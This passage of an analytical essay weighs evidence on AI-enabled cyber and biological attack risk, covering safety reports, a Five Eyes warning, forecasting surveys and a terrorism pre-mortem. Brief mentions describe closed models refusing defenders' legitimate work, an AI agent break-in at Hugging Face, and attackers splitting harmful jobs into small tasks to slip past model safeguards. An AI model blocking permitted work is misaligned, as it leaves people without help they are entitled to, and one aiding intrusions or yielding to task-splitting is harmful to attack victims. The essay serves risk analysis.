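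In November 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed this threshold. That is plausible, because earlier Mythos models produced plans with serious gaps in planning trials. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes detailed reviews of new models, agreed with the decision but doubted that such tests would detect a sudden jump in ability in advance.

The hacking tests partly support his doubt. In one generation, OpenAI's models went from always failing the Zero Energy range to solving it in every completed run. A developer that tests each model before release should still notice a jump of that size if its tests are good, but it would lose the time to prepare. Stronger safeguards might take months to build, while the new model would already be in use inside the company. In biology the tests are less certain, because no harmless exercise closely matches the work that the higher threshold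 describes.

### The international report and the Five Eyes warning

Bengio chaired the International AI Safety Report 2026, which came out in February with contributions from more than 100 experts and the backing of about 30 countries and several international organisations. The contributors reviewed published research and did not run new trials, so they mainly judged how much weight each study deserved. Published tests supported their judgement that agents could not reliably carry out long attacks alone. They were uncertain about biology because the studies' findings conflicted.

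Contributors to the international review also noted that developers added safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make biological weapons. This is accurate but adds nothing to the evidence the developers already had. Such a large review is also slow to produce, and its conclusion about hacking was out of date within months. Its conclusion about biology has lasted better because there has been less new evidence. The contributors described an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may choose useless measures, while those that wait for proof may act too late.

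On 22 June 2026, the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, issued a much blunter warning. Their leaders told businesses in the NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) that advanced AI would fundamentally change both attack and defence, and said, "The timeline is not years, it is months." They advised companies to install security updates faster, replace unsupported systems, limit access and prepare for breaches, though they acknowledged that none of this advice was new.

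The statement contains no data, cases or sources. The agencies probably know of attacks they cannot discuss, so their agreement deserves some weight, but readers cannot tell how much of the warning is based on secret evidence and how much on public tests. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) calls the warning unprecedented and links it to fears that states such as China and Russia could soon catch up with American AI.

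The agencies did not say what would happen or how often, so almost any serious incident would have seemed to confirm their warning, as the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did three weeks later. Some of what they warned of had already happened by June, since Anthropic had reported the espionage campaign the previous November. The warning is best read as advice about how urgently to act, and that advice is sound given the delays in repairing hospital and factory systems.

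### A survey with numbers

In a 2025 survey on AI and biological risk, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, and 22 forecasters with strong records, how likely it was that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in a given year. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

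If those yearly risks stayed constant, the chance of at least one such epidemic in ten years would be about 3% at the lower rate (1 − 0.997¹⁰) and about 14% at the higher rate (1 − 0.985¹⁰). The difference of 1.2 percentage points a year corresponds to an average of at least 1,200 extra deaths a year, although most years would have none.

The median expert in the survey did not expect AI to reach that level before 2030, but tests that the institute arranged with SecureBio suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already done so by April 2025. If the experts' conditional estimates were right, the higher risk already applied when the survey came out. But such an early result might have led the experts to decide that the test was a poorer guide to danger than they had thought.

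The experts' median estimate was much lower, at 0.4%, if suppliers had to screen orders for synthetic DNA and developers kept capable models closed and well protected. Whether to require screening is still up to governments. Keeping capable models closed looks difficult, because Reflection AI's open-weight model outscored experts on the same virology test in 2026.

It will take a long time to learn from events whether 0.3% or 1.5% is closer to the truth. The chance of five years without such an epidemic is 98.5% at the lower annual rate and 92.7% at the higher. Five years without one would therefore be only 1.06 times as likely at the lower rate, which is very weak evidence for it.

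More recent surveys cover a wider range of harms. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes a round of questions put to AI experts, skilled forecasters and members of the public. The questions ranged from a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population to financial losses from cybercrime. The cybercrime forecasts are more useful for judging the forecasters' accuracy, because the losses can be compared with published figures within a few years.

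*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts using the Delphi method, in which people answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. The study classed dangerous AI capabilities, including hacking and biological engineering, as low in probability but high in impact. Some participants disagreed sharply. One wrote that the harm was already severe, and another that even sensible precautions could not keep deaths below 100. Repeated rounds can correct misunderstandings, but they can also draw people towards the majority when nobody has new evidence.

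### Nine predictions about a first attack

Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, by Stephen Casper, Max Kamachee, Jordi Weinstock, Antonia Juelich and others, on 15 October 2026. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has gone wrong and work backwards to the likely causes. The paper examines how mistakes by developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack. It ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major attack of this kind may occur, along with two imaginary scenarios.

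In an interview with Pazzanese (2026), *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?*, Casper explained that he and his co-authors count a terrorist incident as major if it causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, thresholds similar to those in some AI laws. A ransomware gang that did $10 billion of damage for money would not count, because its attack would not be terrorism. Casper expects the attackers to use either an open-weight model or a closed one with poor safeguards.

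That expectation is sensible but hard to prove wrong. Only an attack using a closed model with good safeguards would contradict it, and after such an attack most people would conclude that the safeguards had been poor. To test it fairly, someone would have to rate the safeguards of current models now. They would also have to define "AI-enabled" in advance, because many future attackers will have used a chatbot for something.

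The predictions are about how an attack would happen, so they cannot show how likely one is. They could still be useful before any attack, because if several involve the same weakness, such as a distributor that offers dangerous models without checks, a government can fix it without agreeing on how likely an attack is. The predictions also make it harder for people to claim afterwards that they had expected whatever happened.

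### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the best-known general case against alarm in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. They argue that a new method has little effect until it becomes a useful product and organisations change how they work to use it. Regulation and caution slow this down further in areas where mistakes are dangerous. On their view, high test scores are a poor guide to how soon AI will have large effects on society.

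Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers can make a model safe by controlling the model alone. A request to write a persuasive email might come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model usually cannot tell which, because the difference lies in how the email is used. They therefore think that most protection should come from elsewhere, such as email filters and secure operating systems. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict who may have powerful AI, because restrictions would be hard to maintain as costs fall and would leave everyone dependent on a few companies.

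Events in 2026 supported much of the second argument. The group behind the 2025 espionage campaign had already shown that an attacker can split a harmful job into small tasks. Open-weight models were about half a year behind closed ones in hacking ability, so restrictions provided only a limited delay. Hugging Face's defenders could not get help from some closed models because their legitimate work looked like an attack.

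The argument about slow adoption has held up less well for hacking. Criminals do not need a regulator's approval or a reorganised workforce, and within about a year and a half of the essay, some were using agents for nearly all the work of an intrusion. Slow adoption mainly hurts defenders, such as small hospitals. The essay's comparison with ordinary technology can therefore be right about the economy as a whole but too reassuring about crime. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly reply that the right response to these attacks is the better ordinary security they recommended.

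*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, an essay on the blog of Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard and OpenAI, is more optimistic about hacking. It argues that AI will probably help defenders more in the long run, because cheap programming will let developers fix flaws without giving up new features, and even a small charity could have agents watching its network around the clock. It adds that attackers may gain first if they adopt AI sooner. The essay is less confident about biology. It acknowledges that attackers also face physical obstacles, but suggests that a lack of information may hold them back more with biological weapons than with other mass-casualty weapons. It presents model refusals as a way to gain time to develop better defences, such as early detection of viruses and faster vaccines.

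### Doubts about AI and biological weapons

In "The Reality of AI and Biorisk" (2024), Aidan Peppin and colleagues reviewed research on whether language models might increase biological danger by giving people information and helping them plan, and whether specialised biological tools might do so by helping them design something new. They found few studies, and these were often speculative and rarely transparent about their methods. They concluded from the evidence then available that neither kind of AI posed an immediate risk, and they called for more rigorous tests.

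Skeptics' criticism of the early evidence was fair. The first planning trials found no significant benefit from AI, and some alarming claims rested on showing that a chatbot could repeat facts available elsewhere. But in later trials AI clearly improved the written work of both novices and biologists, so it is no longer reasonable to say, as the skeptics did, that language models add nothing to what people can find on the internet.

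Their argument that information is only one step towards a weapon has also held up. The largest laboratory trial, which partly answered their call for better methods, found that AI models had no significant effect on how many beginners finished the work. The results do not show that models of late 2026 would make as little difference, especially since bad advice explained some of the failures.

*Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) points out that two RAND studies, one by Mouton and colleagues and one by Brent and McKelvey, seem to conflict but used different methods and measured different outcomes. The later, more worrying study therefore does not refute the earlier one. The models had also improved between the two studies.

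### The argument from terrorist history

Governments have overestimated such threats before. *Terrorists and Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2026), from the Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy at West Point, recalls that after September 11 the Bush administration's fear of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction helped lead the United States into war in Iraq. Afterwards, terrorists experimented only with crude weapons that killed few people. The article's full title still refers to "the Possibility of a Dystopian Future".

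Another Combating Terrorism Center article, *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, argues that many of the feared uses of AI remain hypothetical. Terrorists have usually preferred technology that is cheap, accessible, reliable and easy to adapt. Biology has few of those qualities, so this preference is a strong reason not to expect many biological attacks. It is a weaker reason to doubt that terrorists will use AI, which is already cheap and easy to use, though not always reliable.

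CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that extremists will exploit AI as it becomes part of everyday software, with effects that are "cumulative rather than revolutionary". It ranks propaganda and recruitment among the most important uses. Juelich (2026) reports in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the Nigerian jihadist group Boko Haram has integrated AI into its fighting and daily operations. This fits the prediction of gradual change better than the fear of a sudden catastrophe.

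History is a poor guide if AI removes the obstacle that kept past attacks small. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) call the habit of judging future dangers only by past ones the "Lucretius problem". They think analysts cannot list all the catastrophes AI might cause, let alone give each a probability, and propose that analysts systematically invent and refine disaster scenarios. These scenarios can reveal dangers that surveys omit. They can also make unlikely events seem likely, because a detailed story is more persuasive than a vague one even though each added detail makes it less probable. The experience after September 11 is a good reason to estimate each scenario's probability before spending money on it.

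### Interests and shared sources

Developers' interests can bias their judgements of risk in either direction. A warning may encourage rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow, while a reassuring assessment lets a company release a model. Pazzanese reports that Anthropic's prospectus for investors warned that AI could pose an "existential threat to humanity". Companies selling shares have a legal incentive to disclose every risk they can think of, so this warning is weak evidence of what Anthropic believes. OpenAI's announcement in September that it would pause training of its most advanced models is better evidence of sincere concern, because a pause is costly.

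Sceptics have interests too. Peppin and several co-authors worked for Cohere, which sells AI models and would have to pay for any safeguards against biological misuse. Barak's essay expresses his own opinions, but OpenAI employs him. Intelligence agencies may get larger budgets by issuing frightening warnings, and research groups that specialise in catastrophic risk depend on donors who take it seriously. These interests are a reason to give more weight to judgements that go against the interests of the people making them, such as a developer's decision to restrict its own product, but they don't make any particular argument wrong.

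Many of the experts also draw on the same few studies. SecureBio's virology test is used in developers' release decisions, in the forecasting survey and in academic trials, so a flaw in it would affect all three. The papers also share authors, even across different sides of the debate. Casper co-wrote both Peppin and colleagues' sceptical review and the Belfer Center's pre-mortem, and Kapoor co-wrote both the review and "AI as Normal Technology". Casper's two papers are compatible, because the review assessed the models of 2024 and the pre-mortem considers how a future attack might happen.

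Shared evidence limits what a larger survey can add. If *n* experts make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two experts' errors is *r*, their average is as accurate as the average of

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1) × *r*)

independent experts. Suppose *r* is 0.5. The 46 experts in the biological survey would then be worth about two independent ones, and so would the 272 in the Delphi study. The true correlation is unknown, but a new laboratory trial would probably improve the forecasts more than several hundred extra participants.

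Expert judgement is most useful when experts divide a large question into parts that someone can check. Experts in the 2025 survey expected AI to match virologists on a written test years later than it did. The experts and forecasters who predicted the results of the Active Site trial expected many more beginners with AI to complete the core sequence than did. These errors suggest that experts have underestimated how quickly models gain knowledge and overestimated how easily beginners can use that knowledge in a laboratory. An overall probability of catastrophe combines both judgements, so the two errors may partly cancel out and go unnoticed.
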